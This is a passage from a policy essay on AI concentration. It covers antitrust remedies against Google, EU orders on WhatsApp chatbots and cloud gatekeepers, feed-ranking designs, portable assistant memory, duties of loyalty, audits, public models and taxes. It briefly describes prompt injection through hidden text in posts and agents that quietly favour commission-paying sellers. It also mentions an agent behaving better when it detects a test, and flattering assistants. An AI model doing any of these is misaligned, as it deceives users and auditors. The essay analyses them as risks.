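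Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the authorities asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). A group of states argued that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In October, more than a year after the remedies ruling, they were still arguing in the lower court about what the ruling required.

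The case on advertising technology ended similarly. Many websites use a Google program called DFP to manage the advertising space they sell. Google also runs AdX, an exchange that auctions this space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied AdX and DFP together. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell both, but on 2 September 2026 Brinkema ordered changes to the business without breaking it up (ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026)).

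Brinkema's reasons matter for AI because another judge could apply them to a cloud company. Montoya (2026) reports in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex and noted that the government hadn't secured a buyer. She also thought that interoperability and data sharing could achieve the same thing, and that AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. Montoya, a critic of the ruling, replies that potential buyers couldn't commit before inspecting the business, and that Google had repeatedly found new ways to favour itself after dropping old ones.

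The Department of Justice (2026) nevertheless called the ruling a significant victory. DFP and AdX will have to work with Prebid, an open-source system for auctioning advertising space, and AdX will have to send live bids to rival programs. AdWords must stop favouring Google's own exchange in its bidding. These changes could let publishers leave one Google product without losing access to another.

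The order will last six years, though the government had asked for fifteen. The two sides then disagreed about how soon Google must open its ad exchange. The government wanted six months and Google wanted twelve, but Google's wording could make publishers outside the United States wait up to 24 months, according to Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*. If the six years start with the judgment, a publisher in France could spend a third of that time waiting.

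US agencies have tried and failed three times to break up a large technology company, and monopolisation trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come (Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*). An AI company that broke the law in the same way would probably face orders about its conduct rather than a forced sale.

### Who must let an AI assistant in?

AI assistants reach many users through products that other companies own. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, used to let companies such as OpenAI offer chatbots on WhatsApp. It then changed its terms so that, starting in January 2026, the only general-purpose assistant allowed there would be its own, Meta AI. When regulators objected, Meta offered to let rivals back in for a fee.

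On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI chatbots while it investigates the company. The order is an interim measure, a temporary order used when waiting could cause permanent damage. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said Meta's fee was too high for competitors to sustain (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order can last until June 2029, and Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

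Meta said it would appeal, complaining that some of the world's largest companies will get for free a product that many European businesses pay for. This is a fair point about OpenAI, which has a very popular app of its own, but a weaker one about a start-up that can't persuade people to install another app. The full decision, published in October, rejects Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

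European law generally used to require a dominant company to give rivals access to its product only if they couldn't compete without it. In a 2025 case about an app that Google kept off Android Auto, its software for cars, the Court of Justice relaxed this requirement for platforms built for others to use. US courts are much more reluctant to make a company deal with its competitors.

This difference matters for agents that shop. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can buy things on Amazon through a customer's account. Citing laws against unauthorised access to computers, Amazon argued that the agent needed its permission and was disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity answered that an agent acting for a customer should be able to go wherever the customer can. In March 2026 a federal judge provisionally sided with Amazon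 and barred the agent from customers' accounts, but an appeals court soon paused her order.

Amazon has some good reasons to control access, such as preventing fraud. But it also sells advertising that agents don't look at, and it has its own shopping assistant. If Amazon can exclude any agent it chooses, it can decide which assistants are useful for shopping. If it has to admit every agent, though, power may move to the company with the most popular one, which could start charging commissions. A duty to admit agents would therefore work better if the agents' owners also had duties towards shops.

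### Advance rules for gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules before anyone has proved an abuse. Once the Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a particular service, the company has six months to comply with a fixed list of duties. This avoids years of argument about whether a market exists, which company dominates it and what harm that company has done.

A company normally falls under the DMA if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, plus at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). Cloud providers meet the financial threshold, but they sell mostly through contracts with companies, so their users are hard to count. If a bank with ten million customers runs its app on Amazon's servers, the bank might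 count as one user or as ten million.

The Commission can also designate a company after an investigation, even if it doesn't meet the numerical limits. It opened investigations of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure in November 2025, gave its preliminary view in June 2026 and designated both on 8 December, making them the first cloud services under the DMA. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that the Commission called them "important gateways" for businesses and said they had held a leading position for nearly two decades. The Commission also found that proprietary technical features made it hard for customers to leave, and that the companies' large investments in AI were reinforcing their position.

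From June 2027, both companies must let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and must not restrict them from switching between software services on the cloud. Another EU law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching cloud providers from January 2027. How easily customers can move will also depend on technical standards.

These duties should help a business that wants to leave, but they do less for an AI developer that wants to stay and get fair treatment. Kirkwood notes that few of the DMA's duties were written with clouds in mind. Its requirement to offer fair and non-discriminatory terms, for example, covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. A separate investigation into whether the DMA suits cloud computing is still open.

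Amazon says it will challenge the designation in court, and Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). Microsoft's objection has some merit for AI, since Google has more AI computing capacity than either Amazon or Microsoft. But the Commission based its case on the two companies' size and long lead in the wider cloud market, where Google is third.

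### Equal terms, separation and utility rules

A cloud company that also sells AI models could overcharge rival developers for computing. Non-discrimination duties, structural separation and utility regulation are possible remedies. To see how they differ, suppose a unit of computing costs the cloud company $4, and it charges every developer, including its own AI division, $10. To serve a customer, a developer needs one unit and has $2 of other costs.

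| Rule | Price of computing | Lowest price an independent developer can charge | Lowest price the cloud company's own AI division can charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal terms | $10 | $12 | $6 |
| Separation | $10 | $12 | (now independent) |
| Separation and a price limit of $5 | $5 | $7 | (now independent) |

In the first row, the cloud company obeys the rule because it charges everyone the same price. But when its own division pays $10, $6 of that is profit for the company. The division could charge customers $11 and the company would still make $5 on each sale, while an independent developer charging the same price would lose $1. An authority would have to check the gap between what developers pay and what customers pay, not just whether all developers pay the same price.

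However, the cloud company earns more by letting the independent developer make the sale ($6 on the computing) than by undercutting it ($5). It loses money by driving its customer out, unless it expects to raise prices later or fears that the developer will become a more serious threat. An integrated company therefore doesn't always want to shut out its rivals. The danger is greatest when a company values long-term control of AI more than current profits, as several clearly do.

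Equal treatment is also hard to check. Two developers can pay the same price while one waits longer for new chips or gets slower technical support. Structural separation would bar the cloud company from owning an AI developer, so it would have none of its own to favour. The United States tried this with railroads in 1906. Congress banned them from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because some owned coal mines and could charge rival mines more. The Supreme Court soon weakened the ban by allowing railroads to own shares in mining companies. A ban on cloud companies owning AI developers would likewise need to cover large shareholdings and exclusive contracts.

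Separation can raise prices, as the second row shows. Customers who could buy from the cloud company's own division for as little as $6 must now pay at least $12. Separation removes a conflict of interest but doesn't create a second cloud company, so the independent cloud company still has market power and still charges $10.

Utility regulation can limit the price as well. Companies that run electricity grids generally have to serve everyone in their area on equal terms, at prices that a regulator approves. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed applying rules from this tradition to AI. Under a common method, the regulator sets the company's allowed revenue like this:

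allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (rate of return × value of equipment)

Suppose a cloud company has $50 billion of equipment and running costs of $8 billion a year, and the regulator allows an 8% annual return on the equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, depreciation is $10 billion a year and the company may collect $22 billion a year. If it lasts three years, depreciation rises to about $16.7 billion and the company may collect $28.7 billion, which is 30% more. Engineers know fairly well how long a power line lasts, but nobody knows how long today's AI chips will be worth using, and the company has a strong incentive to give a low figure.

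A price limit doesn't produce more chips, either. When chips are scarce and the price is low, developers have to queue, and the regulator must decide who goes first. It would also have to watch every kind of charge, since a supplier can offset a limit on one fee by raising another. A company that earns 8% on whatever it builds may also build too much, though this would be a minor problem during a shortage.

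Utility regulation is best suited to a service that changes slowly and has no realistic competitor. AI computing doesn't fit that description yet, because three large cloud companies and several smaller ones compete for customers. Requiring cloud companies to serve developers on equal terms would be easier to defend now than full price control, as long as someone checked waiting times as well as prices.

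### Should authorities act early or wait?

The cases above took very different amounts of time.

| Case | Lawsuit or investigation began | Ruling on what the company must do | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google search | October 2020 | September 2025 | 4 years 10 months |
| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | September 2026 | 3 years 7 months |
| Amazon and Microsoft clouds | November 2025 | December 2026 | Almost 13 months |
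| Meta AI in WhatsApp | December 2025 | June 2026 | 6 months |

ChatGPT didn't exist when the government sued Google over search, but by the time Judge Mehta decided on remedies, he had to consider how chatbots were changing the market. The two European procedures were faster mainly because the Commission had less to prove. It didn't have to show that Amazon or Microsoft had broken any law, and its order to Meta is only temporary.

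Anti-monopoly campaigners think authorities should use these faster tools more. Open Markets Institute Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers* welcomed the cloud designations, and the AI Now Institute has called for separating cloud computing from AI development. They mainly argue that a court can't bring back competitors that have already failed. Ribera gave a similar reason for acting on WhatsApp. She feared that companies might have to leave the market before an ordinary investigation ended.

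The International Center for Law & Economics prefers targeted enforcement of existing laws. The strong competition among AI models supports its caution about new rules. If regulators had imposed utility rules on OpenAI in 2023, they would have spent years regulating it as a monopoly, which it never became. Rules can also burden small companies the most.

US authorities allowed Facebook to buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC sued to undo the deals in 2020, but lost in November 2025 because the judge found that the company, by then called Meta, no longer had a monopoly now that it competed with TikTok and YouTube. Supporters of early action can say that the FTC should have stopped the deals when it had the chance, while supporters of restraint can say that competition arrived without its help. But few start-ups can count on a parent company that can spend billions on advertising,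 as TikTok's could.

The choice depends on how likely lasting harm is and how much a mistake would cost. An early rule is worth having if:

p × e × H > C

A rule is worth having if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. The expected benefit is the chance that one company would otherwise become entrenched, multiplied by the chance that the rule would prevent this and by the harm avoided. If entrenchment would do $100 billion of harm and the rule costs $10 billion, a rule that always works is worth having when the chance of entrenchment is above 10%. If the rule works half the time, the chance must be above 20%. Nobody can measure these numbers well for AI, but people who disagree about timing often agree about the size of the harm and disagree about the chance of entrenchment or the cost of the rule.

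This reasoning favours different answers for different parts of the industry. Chips and cloud computing have been concentrated for years, so p is higher there than for models. A temporary order to keep access open also does less harm than a break-up if it proves unnecessary, because the authority can withdraw it. The case for reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is strong, because Nvidia dominates its market and the companies haven't merged yet, so no court would have to break them up. Breaking up a model developer is hard to justify at present.

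Waiting would be riskier if AI sped up its maker's research. A company could then gain a decisive lead before a court could schedule a trial, and the evidence that would justify action might arrive too late.

### What competition law can't reach

Google told the appeals court in the search case that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The trial judge found that Google had done more than compete on merit, but the principle is mostly right. Under US law, a company that wins a monopoly with a better product has done nothing illegal, and it may charge what it likes. European law forbids dominant companies from charging unfair prices, but authorities seldom bring such cases because a fair price is hard to determine.

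Suppose a developer's AI improves its own research so quickly that every rival falls two years behind. If the developer buys nobody, signs no exclusive contracts and sells to anyone who asks, merger review and monopolisation law give authorities nothing to work with. The DMA can apply without any wrongdoing, but its duties are about access, data and switching. A customer's right to switch is worth little if the only alternative is two years out of date. This might be an acceptable price for rapid progress, since a rule against building the best product would be absurd. But it leaves the most powerful route to concentration largely outside competition law. (The same law can also get in the way of rivals who agree to slow down for the sake of safety.)

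For a different reason, competition law is also poorly suited to limiting cultural power. Authorities judge a market by its prices, its quality and the choices customers have. If ten companies each had a tenth of the market for AI assistants, it would be highly competitive by the usual measures. But if all ten assistants had similar habits, people would still get much the same advice. Splitting one of the companies in two would not make that advice more varied if both new companies' assistants kept the same habits.

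More competition could make some problems worse. People tend to prefer flattering assistants, so a company that made its assistant more honest might lose customers to one that didn't. This can happen even when each company is acting legally and giving users what they choose.

Some countries consider influence over opinion separately from competition. In the UK, for example, ministers can intervene in a newspaper or broadcasting merger to protect the range of views available to the public, even if the merger wouldn't raise prices. A government could extend this idea to AI assistants by checking how many people get their news from each company's assistant before one company buys another. That would stop one owner from collecting several assistants, but it wouldn't make assistants with different owners less alike.

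## Can technical design leave more control with users?

Competition law can stop a company from buying a rival, but it doesn't determine how a feed ranks posts or which kettle an AI agent buys. Several technical designs would let users make some of these decisions. Researchers have tested the designs for social media feeds on thousands of people, but the designs for AI assistants are newer and much less tested.

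### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform could ask users whether they want to see more posts like the one on the screen, train a model to predict everyone's answers, and give those predictions more weight than clicks. But as Milli and colleagues point out, people rarely answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button, while every scroll and pause produces data.

When Milli and colleagues re-ranked Twitter feeds this way, the feeds became calmer but more one-sided. Many tweets had the same score, because users had answered only yes, no or indifferent. Breaking these ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, instead of at random, made hostile tweets much rarer, and users no longer saw extra content from their own side. But the users hadn't asked for that rule, and on a real platform the company would choose it.

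News feeds show a similar gap between clicks and stated wishes. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults built their own feeds from a fixed set of items. Their choices differed from an engagement-maximising feed more than random selections did, and the engagement feed gave less priority to credible items at the top. However, people may choose worthier news for a researcher than they would read at home.

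Meta has adopted a milder version. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Instagram and Facebook that turns a person's recent activity into a list of interests in plain words. A user can delete "reality TV" or add "painting", and the edit stays in place even if their later behaviour suggests otherwise. In a review, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the listed interests accurate.

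This gives users a say over topics. But the list shows only part of what the system has inferred, and Meta's existing ranking system still determines which painting videos come first. The list may also go unused by most people. Lazar and colleagues note that only a small minority of users typically use such controls, so the default settings matter more.

### Favouring what opponents agree on

Bridging-based ranking favours content that wins approval from people who usually disagree. X uses it for Community Notes, in which volunteers write and rate short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them. Until February 2022, X decided which notes to show mainly by the share of raters who found them helpful. A large group of like-minded raters could therefore get a note shown even if everyone else rejected it.

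The newer system fits the ratings to a formula:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The system estimates people's positions from their past ratings, without being told who is left-wing or right-wing. It places people who tend to approve of the same notes close together. The last term accounts for approval that comes from sharing the note's point of view, and the note's helpfulness is the approval that remains.

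In an invented example, suppose nine in ten raters belong to camp A (position −1) and the rest to camp B (position +1). Suppose also that all raters are equally lenient and the baseline is 0.30. The note's helpfulness is then the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.30, regardless of the camps' sizes.

| | Camp A approves | Camp B approves | All raters approve | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
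| Partisan note | 95% | 5% | 86% | 0.20 |
| Bridging note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the two systems using cut-offs of 84% approval for the old one and a helpfulness of 0.40 for the new one. At those cut-offs, the old system would show only the partisan note and the new one only the bridging note.

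After the change, raters were less clearly split into two camps, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators scored the later notes higher on average, but the sample was small enough that the difference could be due to chance. X also changed in other ways during those months, so the new formula may not explain all of the shift.

Community notes seem to slow the spread of misleading posts once the notes appear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note, and compared each post that received a public note with a weighted mix of similar posts that didn't. A note cut later reposts by 46.1%, but reposts over the post's whole life by only 11.6%. This implies that about three quarters of the sharing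 happened before the note appeared, so even a note that stopped all further sharing would have cut the total by only about a quarter. Other estimates vary widely. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one team that first found a 61% reduction in spread and later found no effect on engagement.

Bertani and colleagues report that only about 13% of posts with a proposed Community Note ever show one, and that the note takes 26 hours on average to appear. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes shown to the public has broadly fallen since May 2024, which could discourage the volunteers who write them. In simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm missed about 1% of helpful notes when every rater judged every note, but over 40% in a larger test of the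 effects of rater bias.

Bridging also measures agreement rather than truth, so a correct note about an election stays hidden if one camp rejects it. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) finds that notes about scams and cryptocurrency fraud easily win approval across camps, while notes on partisan politics often don't. *Community Notes* (2025) says that bridging may neglect claims that can be checked but remain contentious. Bridging is therefore least useful on the subjects where people worry most about corporate influence over opinion.

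### Software between the platform and the reader

X chose bridging for its notes, and Meta is introducing a similar system. Middleware, third-party software that filters or reorders a platform's content, could let users choose a ranking method the platform hasn't adopted.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is technically possible to reorder X's feed without the company's help. The study's 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds before they appeared. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party. The extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed for some users, while others saw more such posts.

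After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. However, The Decoder reports that in the version published in *Science*, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

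In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, testing five ranking systems over six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Two of the five systems individually had a statistically significant effect. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and moved insults and outrage down, and the other added news from 95 credible sources. The system closest to bridging, which replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties, had no clear effect.

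The changes also led participants to report slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and didn't improve their knowledge of the news. Stray and colleagues expect, but haven't tested, that the benefits would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, since their extension couldn't alter what people saw on their phones or what others chose to write.

Even if middleware works, few people use it. Most people read social media in phone apps, which a browser extension can't change. Platforms also keep the behavioural data that a rival ranking service would need, and they can redesign their pages in ways that break an extension. Finding users is expensive too. According to *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, recruiting people for the 2024 experiment through advertisements cost $50–$90 per installation. At $70 each, a start-up would spend $70 million to reach a million people,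 plus the cost of running a language model to read their feeds.

The social network Bluesky removes several of these obstacles because anyone can read its stream of posts and likes and offer a feed inside the app. Willison (2026), in *Serving the For You feed*, describes a feed with around 72,000 users that runs on a gaming PC in its developer's living room. The feed recommends posts liked by people who like the same things as the user. The developer, spacecowboy, estimates in a post of the same title that this setup could in theory serve all of Bluesky's active users, roughly a million people a day.

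A ranking service can be very cheap to run when the data are open. Specialist feeds can also keep an audience. *Paper Skygest* (2026) reports sustained use of a feed of academic papers, and the feed's users also interacted more with posts about research. Running a feed still takes work, and most of the creators interviewed for *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) relied on tools made by other volunteers or small firms. Most feeds selected posts by keyword. If a creator loses interest, the users have to find another feed.

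### A recommender that works for the reader

Lazar and colleagues propose going further, with a language model that gathers material from many sites on the user's behalf. It would keep a description of the user's interests and values, which the user could read and correct, and a record of what it had already shown them. It would look for new items, compare them with the description and explain its choices. A user could tell it to follow their friends on four networks, include one good article from an opposing viewpoint each day and stop at twenty items.

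A recommender built on a language model would need less of a platform's data. An ordinary recommender learns what a video is about from how millions of people react to it, but a language model can infer that from the video itself. It can also serve its first user well without data from a million others. A small company could build such a service on an open-weight model.

Finding the items is harder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million new posts appear each day, each 200 tokens long, and a cheap model costs 10 cents per million tokens. Reading everything would cost $200 per user per day. If a simpler filter first cut the posts to 1,000, the model could read them for 2 cents. But whoever runs that filter decides what the model can choose from, and a few large companies are best placed to run it. Lazar and colleagues reply that the filtering could happen in several stages, and that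 even a single shared index wouldn't need a platform's other powers.

Evidence from Meta supports the view that finding items matters at least as much as ranking them. Guo and colleagues switched off parts of their system for randomly chosen users and measured the share of newly added interests that produced a matching video the same day. Switching off the extra ranking terms lowered this share by 8.7 percentage points, and switching off the dedicated search for matching videos lowered it by 13.7 points. They removed the parts one after another, so a different order might have given different figures. A user's own recommender would have the ranking but might not have the search.

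It could also fail in new ways. A post could contain hidden text that tells the model to recommend it (prompt injection). Some people would find it tiresome to describe what they want, and others would ask only for opinions they already hold. And if everybody reached the internet through one company's recommender, that company would have more power than any platform it replaced. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They also expect platforms to adopt language models in ways that keep the platforms in control, and Meta has done so.

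### Changing assistants without starting again

Easy switching would reduce the dangers of personal agents that Colville describes, but a new assistant lacks what the old one has learned about its user. Suppose someone would need ten hours to teach a new assistant about their family, work and habits, and values their time at $20 an hour. Switching would be worthwhile only if the new assistant were worth at least $200 more to them than their present one. If they could transfer the old assistant's memory in half an hour, that threshold would fall to $10.

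Transferring an AI assistant's memory of a user is technically easier than transferring a social media profile. An assistant can store "vegetarian, hates early flights, has two children" as text that any other assistant can read, while a platform's ranking system stores a person's tastes largely as numbers that other systems can't use. Deciding what the company must hand over is harder. EU data protection law lets people take away data they have provided, but regulators have not extended this right to what a company infers from that data. The company might therefore not have to hand over an inference such as "gets anxious about money", although it could be one of the most useful parts of the memory.

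An agent also needs access to a person's email, calendar and shops. Open protocols, which are shared technical rules for connecting products, can help. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to give assistants a standard way to connect to outside tools and data, and Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different companies pass work to one another. These protocols save a newcomer from building a separate connection to every product, but they can't force Google to give rival agents the same access to Gmail that Gemini gets.

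Openness also puts privacy at risk. Bluesky's Attie lets people create a feed by describing it in ordinary language. According to an article quoted in *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*, Attie can immediately tell what a new user likes because apps on the network share data. That is convenient when the data are public posts, but a portable memory would hold much more private information, and a dishonest app would only have to trick the user into sharing it once.

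### Agents with a duty to their users

Someone who can switch freely may still not notice that their agent is working for somebody else. Suppose an agent is choosing between two kettles. Kettle A would leave its user $12 better off and pay the agent's maker a $1 commission. Kettle B would leave the user $9 better off and pay $6. The agent scores each one like this:

score = benefit to the user + (w × commission)

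If w is 0, the agent chooses kettle A. If w is above 0.6, it chooses kettle B, which leaves the user $3 worse off and earns the company an extra $5. The user gets a decent kettle either way, so they see no reason to complain.

A duty of loyalty would require w to be 0. Lawyers and trustees already owe their clients such duties, and the law professor Jack Balkin has proposed similar ones for companies that hold people's data. Lina Khan and David Pozen, also law professors, object that a company can't be loyal to its users when its managers also owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from exploiting those users. This is a serious problem for a company that makes its money from advertising or commissions, but a smaller one for a company that sells subscriptions, because its shareholders benefit when users are happy enough to keep paying.

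Loyalty is also hard to define. An agent would flatter its user if it always tried to please them, and annoy them if it always did what it considered good for them. And it shouldn't lie to a shop to get its user a refund. A workable duty of loyalty would probably be narrow. It could forbid the agent to let payments affect its choices, ban the use of a person's data against them and require the agent to disclose conflicts of interest. People could still disagree about whether an agent recommended its maker's calendar out of favouritism or because it worked better.

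### Rules that outsiders can check

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec and Anthropic has a constitution, while xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after the episode in May 2025. These rules let outsiders check whether an answer they dislike breaks a promise the company made. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a specific public promise can have legal force. OpenAI's promise that advertisements won't affect ChatGPT's answers is specific enough to test, unlike a promise to be helpful.

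Testing for favouritism takes many attempts. Suppose two kettles are equally good, but only one pays a commission. A fair agent should choose each about half the time. It could easily choose the paying one 55 times in 100 by luck, but it would produce a split as uneven as 550 in 1,000 less than once in 500 such 1,000-choice tests. An auditor could run these tests from outside, much as researchers audited Baidu's AI answers.

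An outsider testing whether an agent favours paying sellers usually doesn't know which sellers pay, and a new test account has no history for the agent to exploit. A company could also make its agent behave better whenever it detected a test. Auditors therefore need records of payments and of changes to the agent's instructions, along with a sample of real conversations from people who have agreed to share them. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms pay for a yearly independent audit. These audits are useful, but an auditor who wants to be rehired may be less thorough.

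Community Notes is a better model in this respect because X publishes the notes and ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), for example, uses a public record from January 2021 to December 2025. Anyone can rerun the algorithm and look for faults without X's permission. An assistant's maker couldn't publish private conversations like this, but it could publish the instructions it gives the assistant, its commercial partners and the date of every change.

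### Why would a company give up control?

Companies have little reason to adopt designs that weaken their hold over users, and even small drops in use matter to them. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the new feed rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day. If people spent half an hour a day there and revenue fell in proportion, the loss would be about 1.2%, or almost $2.5 billion a year on Meta's total 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

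The objection isn't always right, because time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day in the same experiment. Engagement ranking had apparently not produced the feed that kept people on X the longest. Companies may therefore adopt some of these designs voluntarily, especially those that, like Meta's editable interests, keep users on the platform and leave the data with the company. Newcomers such as Bluesky have a different motive, because being open gains them users. But Meta's retreat from open models suggests that companies may become less open once they succeed.

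Platforms need a legal duty to support middleware and portable memory, because these tools are meant to make leaving easier. The duty would have to cover ongoing access to data as well as a one-time download, include what an assistant has inferred about its user, and stop platforms from blocking tools that users have chosen. It should also set security standards for whoever receives the data, since platforms would otherwise have a good excuse to refuse.

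Companies need a legal duty of loyalty to users because a company can sincerely promise loyalty, then drop the promise when it has a new owner or a bad year, and users can't tell from a single purchase whether it has. Audits also need to be a legal duty, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. The auditor should have access to internal records and be chosen by someone other than the company.

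The law is poorly suited to setting detailed rules for how feeds rank posts. It could require platforms to offer a choice of feeds, as EU law already does for the largest ones. But a law that made every feed favour posts approved by people on opposing sides would give the government a say in which opinions people see. An unpopular but just campaign could lose its audience because too few of its opponents approved of it.

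## Can public provision, taxes or ownership rules spread the gains?

Portable data and loyal agents would give users more choice, but the profits from AI would still go to the same owners, and the same people would run the companies. Governments could respond by building their own AI systems, by taxing the gains and distributing the revenue, or by changing who owns and governs the companies.

Sharing income is different from sharing control. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund it built with oil revenue, but the dividend doesn't give residents a vote on where oil companies drill. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel in 2025, the US government gained some control without a share of the income. It took a "golden share", which pays no dividend but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

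### Public computers and public models

Switzerland has built a language model with public money. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They published the parameters, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so people in any country can inspect, change or run the model.

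Training the larger version of Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer with roughly 10,750 Nvidia chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $12 million, about an eighth of the $100 million estimate for GPT-4. The $12 million excludes salaries and failed attempts. Apertus performed roughly as well as open models that Meta had released the year before, so it was not near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 160 times as much compute as Alps contains.

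The US National AI Research Resource gives academics access to computing power, data and software. An official task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The government began with a much smaller pilot in 2024. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed resources to it, so researchers who wanted to depend less on these companies still relied partly on them.

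The European Union's plan is larger. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to build, with private partners, four or five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. That is a large sum for a public research programme, but forecasters expected five US technology companies to invest about as much every 13 days in 2026.

Public projects on this scale can be useful even though they can't match the frontier. Most of the work on OpenRouter went to models well below the best. A public model that translates competently would limit what companies could charge for translation. Apertus also covers Romansh, a Swiss language with too few speakers to interest most companies. A university with its own chips can study a company's products without asking the company for computing time.

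Public provision spreads some control as well as some income, though less than the word "public" suggests. The chips still come mostly from Nvidia, so a government that builds a data centre to reduce concentration among model developers also pays the dominant chipmaker. People in any country can download Apertus, the Swiss public model, but governments usually reserve time on public computers for their own researchers and firms.

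Governments already spend a lot on AI infrastructure that they don't own. The AI Now Institute points out that US states and towns stand to lose billions of dollars in revenue through the tax breaks that companies demand before they build data centres. Amazon received a $1 billion package in Oregon. A government could ask for something in return, such as computing time for local universities or shares in the company, but a company with several places willing to host it could refuse.

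### Which taxes still work when wages shrink?

Tax revenue can fall even as the economy grows. Most OECD countries tax income from labour much more heavily than income from capital, as Ieong, Saputra and colleagues explain in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country taxes wages at 35% and capital income at 15%. AI raises national income from $100 billion to $130 billion, but wages fall from $60 billion to $30 billion, and the rest is capital income. Tax revenue then drops from $27 billion to $25.5 billion.

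In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) are cautious about the obvious answer, which is to tax capital more. They find that in the first of two future stages, when AI displaces workers, taxes on consumption may become the main source of revenue. Their article *The future of tax policy* (2026) adds that governments should distinguish final services from productive investment. For example, a tax on an AI assistant that plans someone's holiday falls on consumption, while a tax on the computing that a drug company uses for research makes its next drug more expensive to develop.

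The difference grows with time. Suppose someone has $100 that could earn 10% a year.

| | Spends it now | Invests for 30 years, then spends it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | $100 | $1,745 |
| Tax takes 20% of all spending | $80 | $1,396 |
| Tax takes half of each year's return | $100 | $432 |

The spending tax takes a fifth in both columns, so waiting is as worthwhile as before. The tax on returns takes three quarters of what a patient investor would otherwise have had. If machines can do nearly all work, including building more machines, slower investment also means slower growth for everyone else.

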